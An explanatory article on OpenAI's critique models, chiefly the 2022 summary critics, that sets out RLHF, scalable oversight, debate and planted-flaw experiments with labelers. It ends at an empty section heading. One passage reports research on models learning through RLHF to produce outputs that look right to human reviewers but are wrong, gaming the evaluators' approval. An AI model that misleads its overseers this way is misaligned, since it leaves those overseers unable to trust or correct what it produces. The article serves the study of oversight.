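# OpenAI's critique models, from summary critiques in 2022 to CriticGPT in 2024

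## Why train models to criticize other models' answers?

A critique model, or critic, is a language model that developers have trained or prompted to find fault with answers. It reads a question and an answer, usually one written by another model, and writes a critique that names a specific flaw, such as a missing fact in a summary or a bug in a program. OpenAI developed two generations of critics between 2022 and 2024. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) described models that criticized summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that criticized code. Both generations were meant to help labelers, the people OpenAI pays to write, compare or rate model outputs. Labelers' judgments steer the training of chat models, so training can reward the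 flaws that labelers miss.

### Training on human judgment

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. This makes it fluent, but it does not make it follow instructions. Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores an answer for helpfulness or honesty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a crude formula does harm because a model can learn to satisfy it without doing what its designers intended.

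Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around the problem by learning the score from people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this could work for Atari games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of segments of an agent's behavior, and the agent learned from their preferences. They had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Their procedure ran as follows:

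1. Labelers write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model trains to imitate them. This kind of training on examples is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model generates several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and labelers rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to predict which answer a labeler would prefer.
3. The language model answers a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

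Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. This is a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model's answers win. Ties, where allowed, count as half a win.

A reward model can also improve answers without the third step. In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a perfect scorer picks the better of two answers, and labelers compare its pick with the first answer drawn. Half of the time the pick is the first answer, which is a tie and counts as half a win. The other half of the time the pick is better, so the win rate is 75%.

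During step 3, the reward model judges the model's answers in place of the labelers, and it has learned their blind spots along with their preferences. If labelers always notice a program that crashes but overlook one that mishandles a rare input, they will prefer the program with the hidden bug, and training will remove the crashes but leave the bug. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), the post that announced the summary critics, warned of outputs that "look good to humans but have errors we systematically fail to notice." Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI systems that do research will make errors of this kind, because training for human approval concentrates mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

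The size of the effect in ordinary training is much less clear. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with RLHF and gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. People approved more of the outputs after RLHF, although hardly any more were correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

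Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this experiment. The code cut the texts so short that 86 to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the text, so it could reward persuasive wording but could hardly reward correctness. When they repaired one of the settings and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead. That incentive follows from the design of RLHF, but the 2024 experiment is weak evidence of how strong it is.

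### The bet on checking

Scalable oversight usually refers to methods that help people judge AI outputs they could not judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents two definitions that stress different obstacles. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote about making effective use of limited human oversight, which is mostly a matter of cost. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues wrote about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, a problem that more labeling will not solve if the labelers cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

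Critiques are a bet that a person can check a reported flaw more easily than find it. A small bug that McAleese and colleagues use as an illustration shows why this is plausible. A user asks for a Python function that returns a list of n empty lists. A correct version ends with this line:

`return [ [] for _ in range(n) ]`

A labeler then replaces it with this one:

`return [ [] ] * n`

With n set to 3, both versions print three empty lists, so a reviewer who looks at the output will see no difference. But the multiplication creates only one inner list and refers to it three times, so if you add 5 to the first inner list, it appears in all three. To find this bug unaided, a reviewer must already know how Python repeats lists or happen to run the right test. The critique that goes with the example explains both the shared list and the effect of editing it, which someone new to the problem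 can confirm by typing two lines of code.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They noted that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging whether "yes" is correct takes as much work as answering the question. They thought that also asking for an explanation would make evaluation easier again, since an explanation is typically easier to check than to come up with.

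### Recursive reward modeling, book summaries and debate

Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, based a training scheme called recursive reward modeling on this assumption. A user first trains an assistant on a simple task with ordinary feedback. The assistant then helps the user evaluate a more capable agent, and that agent can help evaluate the next. In their example, an agent writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose to help the user judge the novel.

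For the assistants to help, each one's task must be simpler than the task it helps evaluate. Together, they must also check everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the plot is consistent, training gives the novelist agent no incentive to keep it consistent. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in later agents.

OpenAI tried a form of the scheme on books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a model summarize short passages, then summarize the joined summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Labelers compared summaries at different levels of this process, judging each only against its immediate input. At the higher levels that input was a set of shorter summaries, so a labeler could give feedback without reading a 100,000-word novel. Collecting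 the same feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per data point. The final test used 40 popular books from 2020, which labelers read in full. They gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, but on average its summaries were still much worse than those people wrote.

The project also showed how assistance can mislead. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A labeler who works from that summary cannot notice the mistake. A critique can also be wrong, but it carries less of this risk because it points to a particular place in the answer, which the labeler can check.

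Debate is a proposal for cases where the help itself needs checking. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes two AI agents that answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, until a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each agent is trained to win. For example, when asked where the user should go on vacation, one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first agent objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time. The other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every destination, because the agents steer the discussion to the point that decides the answer.

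All this depends on the claim that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues put this claim at the center of their proposal and regarded it as a matter for experiment. In their own toy test, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels revealed, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Years later, it was still unsettled whether the claim holds for human judges and hard questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) lists problems that researchers would have to solve before debate could support a compelling argument that an AI system is safe.

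A single critique, followed by a human verdict, amounts to a debate that stops after the first objection.

### An analogy from complexity theory

Irving and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect objections to help, which Saunders and colleagues applied to critiques. It comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much computation they need. They treat the person as a computer with modest power and the model as one with unlimited power. How hard a problem the person can supervise then depends on what the person is asked to do.

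| The person's job | Training method | What the person must be able to judge | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the answer | Supervised fine-tuning | The question itself: H(q) | P |
| Check the answer | RLHF | Whether answer x is right: ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Check a critique of the answer | Debate or recursive reward modeling with two steps | Whether answer x survives critique y: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |

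Here q is the question and H is the person's verdict. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every."

A person who trains a model by writing answers can teach it only what that person can do. Checking answers allows the person to teach more, because some answers are easier to check than to find. For example, a round trip that visits every point of a large network exactly once may take impossibly long to find with known methods, but anyone can trace a proposed route and confirm that it works. Other answers are too hard to check directly. Nobody can tell by reading a long program that it handles every possible input correctly, but a critic can name one input on which it fails, and the person can run the program on that input to confirm the failure. The person then checks only critiques, and the model is rewarded for an answer that has no valid critique.

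A critic of the critiques adds another level of checking. With perfect play, a debate of many rounds can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes finding the best moves in many board games.

Irving and colleagues say that these are analogies. In the mathematics, the critic finds a flaw whenever there is one, and the judge never errs. A real critic may miss a flaw because it is weak, so the lack of a critique proves little about the answer. Real judges can also err, and Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one.

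They also doubt that every task contains an easier one. A proposal for dealing with climate change may raise hard economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. A critique of such a proposal can be as hard to judge as the proposal itself, in which case the person gains nothing by judging the critique instead. Critiques seem most likely to help when they come with their own test, as the one about the list bug does.

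Two standard measures of a critic's performance are precision, the share of reported problems that are real, and recall, the share of real problems that the critic reports. If a program has four bugs and a critic reports five problems, three of them real, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. Low precision wastes the labeler's time or misleads them, while low recall leaves flaws unreported, which training can then reward. McAleese and colleagues use the two terms informally because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real program.

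### Critiques for people and critiques for models

A model can also use a critique to revise its own answer. This is self-correction, which McAleese and colleagues distinguish from scalable oversight. Self-correction uses extra computation to improve the answer, while oversight leaves the answer unchanged and tries to improve a person's judgment of it. Self-correction has had mixed results, and by their account it has succeeded more clearly when the model receives additional information during the correction than when it has only its own critique.

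Saunders and colleagues trained their models both to critique answers and to revise them, but the complexity analogy gave them a reason to prioritize helping the human judge. Learning to revise from human edits requires people who can produce the better answer themselves, which is the job in the first row of the table. Revision may help a great deal while the model's computation is the bottleneck, but on this view it should become less useful as models grow stronger and the person's ability becomes the limit.

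## How were models taught to criticize summaries in 2022?

The critique models that OpenAI announced in June 2022 were GPT-3-style language models trained to predict critiques written by labelers. Saunders and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, although it had helped InstructGPT considerably. They noted that a model trained only by imitation is unlikely to raise an objection that no labeler would have written.

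The main task was topic-based summarization. A labeler read a passage and asked about one aspect of it, such as the tension in a story or the duties of a ministry. The answer summarized what the passage contained on that topic, usually in two to ten sentences. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. Labelers had to choose topics that required more than a keyword search and called for details a general summary would leave out. They usually added one topic that the passage did not cover, where the correct response was "No answer." OpenAI acknowledged that people do not find such summaries difficult and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one.

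### One model, six tasks

A single model learned six related tasks, which an example from the paper illustrates. The passage is a short story about a quiet king who gives no orders and does the work himself. Its last words are "Minecraft Steve," the name of the default character in the video game Minecraft. Asked to summarize the story's setting, the model describes a medieval kingdom without mentioning the game.

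| Task | What the model receives with the passage | Output in the example | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Question | The story takes place in a medieval kingdom | 6,235 |
| Judge critiqueability | Question, answer | "Yes": the answer has a flaw | 31,279 |
| Critique | Question, answer | "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." | 15,277 |
| Judge helpfulness | Question, answer, critique | "Yes": the critique is valid and useful | 41,724 |
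| Refine using a critique | Question, answer, critique | The kingdom is now "in the video game Minecraft" | 14,323, shared with the next row |
| Refine without a critique | Question, answer | The old answer, plus a sentence at the end that places the story in a video game | See previous row |

The more than 6,000 topical questions covered over 2,000 passages. For the last task, the researchers deleted the critiques from half of the refinement examples. They also kept data from an earlier phase of the project, when labelers worked on ordinary question answering and general summaries. This added 43,285 answers and 19,194 critiques, so the model was trained on more critiques of other kinds of answers than of topic-based summaries.

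Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to answer and to criticize, because a separate critic that had learned less than the answering model would be a poor check on it. If only the answering model had learned that Steve comes from Minecraft, a separate critic could read the story and find nothing wrong with the medieval kingdom. When one model does both jobs, whatever it has learned is available for each. It may still fail to use that knowledge, and the project's gap measurements suggest that some of the problems it can detect never appear in its critiques.

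### Three rounds of labeling

Most of the tasks take a model's output as input, so the researchers collected data in rounds and retrained the model after each one. In the first round, labelers wrote questions and answers, and the researchers trained a model on only these.

In the second round, labelers read several of the model's answers to each question, ranked them, and rated each from 1 to 7. Then they wrote critiques, starting with the most serious. Each critique had to be specific and stick to one flaw, so "This answer could be better" was not acceptable. Labelers graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one below. They also sorted flaws into types, including coverage (missing relevant information), accuracy (incorrect information) and coherence (confusing or bad writing). When the researchers also wanted refinements,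 labelers fixed the flaws one at a time, with each new version building on the last.

This round also produced the critiqueability labels. An answer counted as flawed if the labeler wrote a critique of it and as flawless otherwise. Labelers had to write at least one critique for any answer they rated below 7. An answer was therefore labeled flawless whenever the labeler overlooked its error, and the experiment with assisted labelers showed that such oversights were common.

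In the third round, the model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each answer, and labelers marked which were valid and useful. If none was, they judged whether a useful critique was possible and could write one themselves. Helpfulness has more training examples than any other task because of this round.

### Reading a score from "Yes" and "No"

A critique example in the training data contains a passage, a question and an answer, followed by a prompt that asks whether the answer deserves a critique. The labeler's reply is "Yes" and then the critique. To get a critique from the trained model, the researchers supplied the "Yes", so the model had to write a critique even if the answer was perfect.

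They therefore needed a way to tell when a critique was worth having. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could read off how likely "Yes" and "No" were instead of drawing one of the two at random:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. The formula gives the critiqueability score when the question is whether an answer has a flaw, and the helpfulness score when the question is whether a critique is valid and useful. The critiqueability score can show whether to ask for a critique, and the helpfulness score can rank several critiques of the same answer. Both scores make best-of-N sampling possible without a separate reward model.

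In one of the paper's randomly chosen samples, the model replied "No answer" to a question about domestic violence statistics, although the passage contained some, and the critiqueability score was 0.92. A good summary of the ways to accompany Bach's motets scored 0.18, and the labeler rejected all three critiques of it. Another summary misspelled "principles" as "principals." Critiques that gave the correct spelling had helpfulness scores between 0.58 and 0.73, while two that proposed adding a letter scored 0.13 and 0.15.

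The scores were also sometimes wrong. A critique that a short biography left out a father's opposition to his daughter's marriage scored 0.83, but the labeler rejected it. The labels were inconsistent too. For one story, a critique that the answer "could mention the Transitioners" was labeled helpful, but one that it "should mention the Transitioners" was not. Labelers agreed about 75% of the time when comparing critiques, no more often than when comparing answers. A model trained on such labels cannot sharply distinguish useful critiques from nitpicks.

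### Better than InstructGPT, worse than people

Labelers judged whether the critiques were helpful, and quality was measured by how often they were. The comparison used only answers in which people had found a flaw, so a valid critique was always possible. The baseline was an InstructGPT-style model trained from the same pretrained model as the best critic. It was given either only instructions to criticize or instructions with a few examples.

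The trained critic wrote helpful critiques more often than the baseline did, but substantially less often than people. Because a critic can get good ratings by listing trivial faults, labelers also marked which critiques were clearly helpful. Saunders and colleagues were surprised at how useful the InstructGPT-style critiques were, given that the model had never trained on the task. This suggests that much of the ability came from general training and that the labelers' critiques then improved it.

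### Do larger models criticize themselves better?

A larger model should be better at spotting mistakes, but the mistakes in its own answers should also be subtler, so it is not obvious whether self-critique should improve as models grow. Saunders and colleagues compared five pretrained models of different capability. The models had trained on different text, which made the number of parameters a poor measure of scale, so the researchers ordered them by how well each predicted the labelers' writing after fine-tuning.

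The larger models' answers were harder to criticize. Labelers found no flaw in more than 30% of the strongest models' answers, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models' answers. Larger models still wrote helpful critiques of their own answers more often, both across all answers and when the researchers counted only those in which labelers had found a flaw.

Pairing every critic with every answering model separated the effect of the critic's size from that of the answering model's size. Larger critics did better on the same answers, and answers from larger models were harder for the same critic to criticize. When both grew together, as they do in self-critique, the critic's improvement outweighed the added difficulty. OpenAI's announcement said that scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing.

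This trend is encouraging for the hope that critics will keep up with the models they check, but it is based on five models and one task. Saunders and colleagues noted that the training data included more critiques of larger models' outputs, although they thought this made little difference. They also did not know whether the trend would continue if both the answers and the critiques were trained with reinforcement learning. That could matter a great deal, because reinforcement learning would reward answers for escaping criticism, which imitation does not.

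### Four tasks with known answers

Summaries have no answer key, so the results above depend on labelers' opinions. The researchers therefore repeated the self-critique test on four synthetic tasks, for which a program could check both the answer and the critique:

- **Addition.** The model adds two six-digit numbers, and a critique names a wrong digit and its correct value. For 505579 + 900050, one model answered 1505629. The critique was that the sixth digit from the right should be 4.
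- **3-SAT.** The model receives a logical formula made of many short clauses and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. A critique names a clause that fails. For instance, the clause "not g, or f, or a" fails if g is true while f and a are false.
- **Alphabetizing.** The model sorts a list of words. A critique names a missing word, an extra word, or two neighbors in the wrong order.
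- **RACE.** The model answers two multiple-choice questions about a passage from a reading test of that name. A critique names the question with the wrong answer and gives the right one.

The researchers chose tasks in which checking a critique is easier than checking the whole answer. In 3-SAT, for example, a person can confirm a critique by looking at three variables, however long the formula is. They also adjusted the difficulty, for example by changing the number of digits, so that the task was hard but possible for most of the models.

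The researchers first trained each model on 100,000 correct solutions. They then sampled the model's answers and added 100,000 examples of judging whether an answer could be criticized, half of them with wrong answers, plus a critique of each wrong answer. The checking program supplied all the labels.

In the synthetic tasks too, larger models generally criticized their own wrong answers better, but the pattern was less consistent from task to task. Differences between model sizes are also harder to interpret than they were for summaries, where all five models trained on the same data. In the synthetic tasks, each model trained on critiques of its own errors, so a difference between two models may come from their data as well as their size. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to regard the improvement with scale as a fundamental trend.

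### Rewriting answers with critiques

The researchers also tested whether critiques help a model revise its answers by comparing revisions made with and without a critique. To revise with a critique, the model wrote up to eight, picked the one with the highest helpfulness score and used it to revise the answer. If the original answer looked better by its critiqueability score, the researchers kept it. Labelers then compared the result with the original answer.

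For the larger models, rewriting improved on the original answer, with or without a critique. Neither kind of rewriting had much effect for small models, and when the researchers removed the option of keeping the original, small models were exceptionally bad at using critiques. Rewriting with a critique worked better than rewriting without one only if the model selected the critique from several candidates. Drawing more candidates seemed to help further, although the results were noisy.

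One sample shows why a critique may add little. The model had summarized an article about a 1997 cricket tournament without mentioning who won. The selected critique was that the summary should name the winner, and the model's rewrite added a sentence saying that Sri Lanka won. When it rewrote the summary without a critique, it added the same sentence.

In another sample, a summary of a dispute in Washington, D.C., quoted the local Black Lives Matter chapter, which had called the mayor's actions a way "to appease white liberals." The critique was that the summary left out Donald Trump's views. The rewrite added them but also attributed the chapter's accusation to Trump, apparently in error. The labeler still ranked the rewrite above the original.

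Saunders and colleagues also doubted that critiques were worth the computation. Writing eight critiques and one revision takes roughly as much computation as writing eight fresh answers. Picking the best of eight fresh answers by critiqueability score worked about as well as revising with the best of eight critiques. Picking the best of eight rewrites made without critiques seemed to work better still. The 2022 results therefore show that large models can use their own critiques, but not that this is the best use of computation.

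### Later evidence on self-correction

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that finding a flaw is usually harder for a model than fixing it. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems and counted an answer as successful only if it met every item on a checklist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose only from 29.5% to 31.3% over five turns when it revised its answers unaided, but reached 94.7% when the researchers told it which items it had missed. A large gain was likely because the feedback came from the same checklist as the score, but the result shows that the model could make the corrections once it knew what was wrong.

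Models seem to have particular trouble correcting their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that they often leave an error in their own output uncorrected but correct the same error when it comes from outside. Reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before they answer, often appear to check their work, but *First Try Matters* (2025) found that these checks mostly confirm the first answer and rarely change it.

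Training the critic can help a lot. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) showed a model the correct solution along with a flawed attempt, which made the flaw easier to find. They then trained the model to give the same feedback without seeing the solution. On the hardest science problems, the model solved 2.1% when revising with an untrained critic and 21% with the trained one.

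In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to write mathematical proofs, list their flaws and revise them, a combination close to that of 2022. Before this training, the proof writer tended to call its own work correct even when a separate critic easily found errors. A critic rewarded only for giving the right overall grade could invent flaws, so they used another model to check whether the reported flaws existed. This was much like judging helpfulness in 2022, except that the judgment became part of the reward.

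The 2022 finding that small models revise badly has held up. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the answering model, the critic and the reviser separately. A reviser that was too small could make answers worse. The critic's size mattered much less, and revising with critiques from even the smallest critic worked better than revising without a critique. On news summaries, the smallest critic raised the share of key points covered by about five percentage points.

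Whether revision helps also depends a lot on how easily a model can check its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revisit their answers without outside feedback. On logical formulas like those in 3-SAT, revision removed about 66% of the errors on average and almost never made a correct answer wrong. On exam questions that require expert knowledge, the gains were smaller, and revision changed up to 9% of all answers from right to wrong.

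Saunders and colleagues suspected that the extra computation behind such gains might do more good elsewhere. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested this on mathematics problems with small open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. None of the tested methods reliably beat sampling several answers and keeping the most common one, when both generated the same amount of text. At 7 billion parameters, two methods in which the model criticizes its answer or reflects on it and then tries again scored 3.6 to 10.1 percentage points lower than sampling. This supports the 2022 caveat for small models and short answers. It is weaker evidence about summaries, because two good summaries rarely share the same wording, so there is no most common answer to keep.

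## How much did the critiques help people find flaws in summaries?

In the main test of the 2022 critics, labelers who saw the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws in summaries than labelers who worked alone, in about the same time. Because that count can also rise when people accept wrong complaints, Saunders and colleagues measured the share of deliberately planted flaws that labelers found. It rose from 27% to 45% with critiques. This is good evidence that the critiques helped, although assisted labelers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

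### Six labelers for each question

Each labeler received a passage, a question about it and a summary, and wrote as many different critiques of the summary as they could. They were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. They had no time limit but were supposed to spend long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. They also rated the summary from 1 to 7 and marked the severity and type of each flaw.

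The researchers chose passages longer than those in the training data, roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, because they expected help to make more difference there. Every question came with three summaries:

- **A model summary**, written by the same model that wrote the critiques.
- **An honest summary**, written by a labeler who was trying to do the task well.
- **A misleading summary**, written by the same labeler to contain a severe flaw that would take readers a long time to find. It might contradict something the passage only implies, or leave out an important detail that is easy to overlook.

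Six labelers who had not seen the passage before worked on each question. Three of them judged one summary each without help, and the other three judged the same summaries with help.

To help a labeler, the model wrote eight critiques with varying amounts of randomness. The researchers removed duplicates and sorted the rest by helpfulness score. Labelers saw these scores and could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and edit it.

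### More flaws, mostly small ones

Labelers found more flaws in all three kinds of summary when they had critiques to help them. For the model's summaries, the share they criticized rose from 54% to 78% with help, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9. If the additional criticism was sound, unassisted labelers had wrongly judged about a quarter of the model's summaries flawless.

In one of the paper's samples, the narrator of a short story finds a coworker dead on the golf course where they both work, but a labeler's honest summary placed the scene at "the court." The unassisted labeler gave the summary 7 out of 7 and wrote no critique, while the assisted labeler adopted a critique that corrected the location.

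Much of the gain was in less important flaws. Labelers' reports of minor flaws and missing information increased the most, though they also found more major and critical flaws and modestly more factual errors. In one sample, the model had listed the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury, starting with the government's annual budget. The unassisted labeler gave the list a 7. The assisted labeler gave it a 5 after adopting a critique that it didn't call the Treasury the government's finance department. That critique's helpfulness score was only 0.17, so a lower rating is not always more accurate.

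Labelers mostly kept the model's wording, editing only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unassisted labelers wrote in total. Since the total rose by about half with assistance, assisted labelers must have written roughly half as many critiques of their own as unassisted labelers did. Some of this drop is harmless, because labelers don't need to repeat critiques the model has already made. It would be a problem if they also stopped looking for flaws the model had missed, but the experiment did not test this separately.

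Help hardly changed the time that labelers took. Each additional critique took about a minute to write, and this explained the small increase.

### Four critiques or eight?

Earlier in the project, the researchers had compared two amounts of help:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Critiques found per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| Four | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 |
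| Eight | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 |

The first four critiques added 0.32 to the number of flaws found, and the next four added another 0.25. Labelers who saw four critiques were about half a minute faster than the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The ± figures are one standard error, so a 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far on each side.

With eight critiques, labelers found 77% more critiques than they did alone, a larger gain than in the main experiment. But this trial didn't check whether the critiques it counted were valid, so it is unclear how much of the gain from the longer list came from real flaws and how much from giving labelers more complaints to accept.

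### Did labelers accept bad critiques?

A labeler who reads eight plausible objections may adopt one that is wrong. Nobody had an answer key for the summaries, so the extra critiques could have been misleading critiques of good summaries. For the misleading summaries, however, the labeler who planted the flaw knew what was wrong and wrote the intended critique, usually one per summary. That labeler later checked whether the other labelers had found the flaw and judged whether each of their other critiques was valid.

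One misleading summary described the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs. In the honest version, the ministry prevents offenses by "the police service and ministry staff." The labeler who wrote the misleading version changed the police to judges, but the passage gives the ministry no authority over judges. The unassisted labeler overlooked this and complained twice about missing duties. The assisted labeler adopted a critique that pointed out the false claim.

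Labelers could also miss a flaw despite seeing critiques. The misleading summary of the Isle of Man Treasury left out a closing statement that the Treasury handles almost 50 responsibilities. The assisted labeler missed this omission and instead adopted a critique that the summary confused the Treasury with its customs division. The model had given that critique a helpfulness score of 0.04.

Across all the misleading summaries, the results were as follows. The last row is an estimate derived from the two rows above it.

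| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Invalid critiques per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

A rise from 27% to 45% is an increase of two thirds, although the paper's list of contributions gives it as 50%. The measurement is too imprecise for the exact ratio to matter much. Treating the two groups as independent gives the difference of 18 percentage points a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, and a 95% range of about 4 to 32 points. The critiques very probably helped, but the effect could have been anywhere from slight to more than doubling the share of flaws found.

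The share of critiques that were valid barely changed, from 73% without help to 71% with it, so labelers did not become much less careful about what they accepted. Without help, they produced 0.62 valid critiques per summary, which at that validity rate implies 0.85 critiques in total, 0.23 of them invalid. With help, they produced 0.96 valid critiques per summary, which implies 1.35 in total, 0.39 of them invalid. Labelers with help therefore wrote about half a critique more per summary, and roughly a third of that addition was invalid.

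Saunders and colleagues also reported that assisted labelers found more critiques that were both valid and novel, but the difference was 0.06 with a standard error of about 0.08, so it could easily be chance. The results for planted flaws and for valid critiques overall are strong.

The labeler who judged validity knew the passage well, having written both an honest and a misleading summary of it, but this was still one person's opinion. The critic was also trained on critiques by the same pool of labelers, so it had learned the kinds of objection they tend to make and accept. People outside the pool might have judged some of its critiques differently.

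### Planting flaws when there is no answer key

Jan Leike, one of the researchers, considered the planted-flaw test more important than the result for summaries. In a February 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he credited Saunders with the idea and described the test as a randomized controlled trial. Someone makes an answer worse in a known way. An evaluator then sees either the original or the altered version, with or without help, and tries to find the flaw. Researchers can compare any two kinds of help by how often evaluators succeed.

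The method doesn't require anyone to know the perfect answer, which is its appeal. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview published by Filan (2023), Leike compared it with sandwiching, in which non-experts use AI help on a problem and experts then check their conclusions. Experts can be wrong, and they often disagree on questions such as how to make advanced AI safe. Non-experts may also know too little to use the help. In preliminary experiments at OpenAI, people who could not program had to use an assistant to find problems in code, and they did not know what to ask it.

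Filan objected that someone must still judge whether the altered answer is really worse. Leike agreed that "ground truth" was too strong a term, but replied that the person who makes the change can explain why the answer is worse, and others can check that explanation far more easily than they could find the flaw.

It is harder to make planted flaws resemble the ones that models produce on their own. When an audience member at the talk asked whether the results meant that the planted flaws were less subtle than those in the AI summaries, Leike conceded that people may plant flaws that are not hard to find. Some of the paper's samples support this. One misleading summary answered a question about asynchronous programming with just "No answer", although the article plainly discussed the topic. Most of the flaws cannot have been this obvious, since unassisted labelers found only 27% of them,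 but that average combines very easy cases with harder ones.

Leike suggested letting AI systems plant the flaws, or keeping only those that unassisted people miss. Another audience member pointed out that an AI assistant might then detect traces of the editing without understanding the flaw. Leike agreed that these traces could be hard to remove. McAleese and colleagues later used planted flaws to test critics on code.

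### The comparison experiment that OpenAI abandoned

For RLHF, labelers have to find flaws in answers and also rank the answers to train the reward model. Saunders and colleagues first tried to measure whether critiques improved these comparisons.

The researchers had no answer key, so they treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as correct. They then tested whether one person with critiques came closer to that judgment than one person without. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the model's critiques produced a small one that could have been noise. Help made comparisons faster, but measuring accuracy required much more labeling, so the researchers dropped this design and counted critiques instead.

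The evidence for the 2022 critics is incomplete, because their critiques helped people notice more flaws but did not clearly help them choose the better of two answers. This can happen particularly when most of the new flaws are minor and both answers have some. Human-written critiques did help people choose, which suggests that the setup could detect useful help and that the model's critiques were not yet good enough to show a clear effect.

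The test was also somewhat unfair to the model. Its standard was the judgment of five unassisted people, so if a critique reveals a flaw that all five overlooked, the assisted person may make the better choice and still be marked wrong. The planted flaws avoid this problem, so they are the cleanest evidence in the paper.

The researchers did not train a summarizer on the judgments labelers made with the critiques, though they proposed this as a next step. The experiment therefore shows that critiques changed what labelers noticed, but not that they led to a better model.

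### An easy task

The summaries were quick to evaluate, so critiques could save little time. Saunders and colleagues warned that the gains might not carry over to harder tasks. In principle, critiques should matter most on tasks where people struggle to evaluate answers alone, but bad critiques are also harder to recognize on those tasks.

The researchers also acknowledged that labelers might trust the model too much, and that some of the critiques they accepted were nitpicks. Labelers agreed only about 75% of the time, so the judgments behind the results were noisy. In his 2023 talk, Leike called the effect of the critiques fairly subtle and hoped for a stronger one. The experiment was a promising first test on realistic text, but it did not show that critiques can keep human judgment reliable on tasks that people cannot evaluate by themselves.

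### Later tests of the same kind of help

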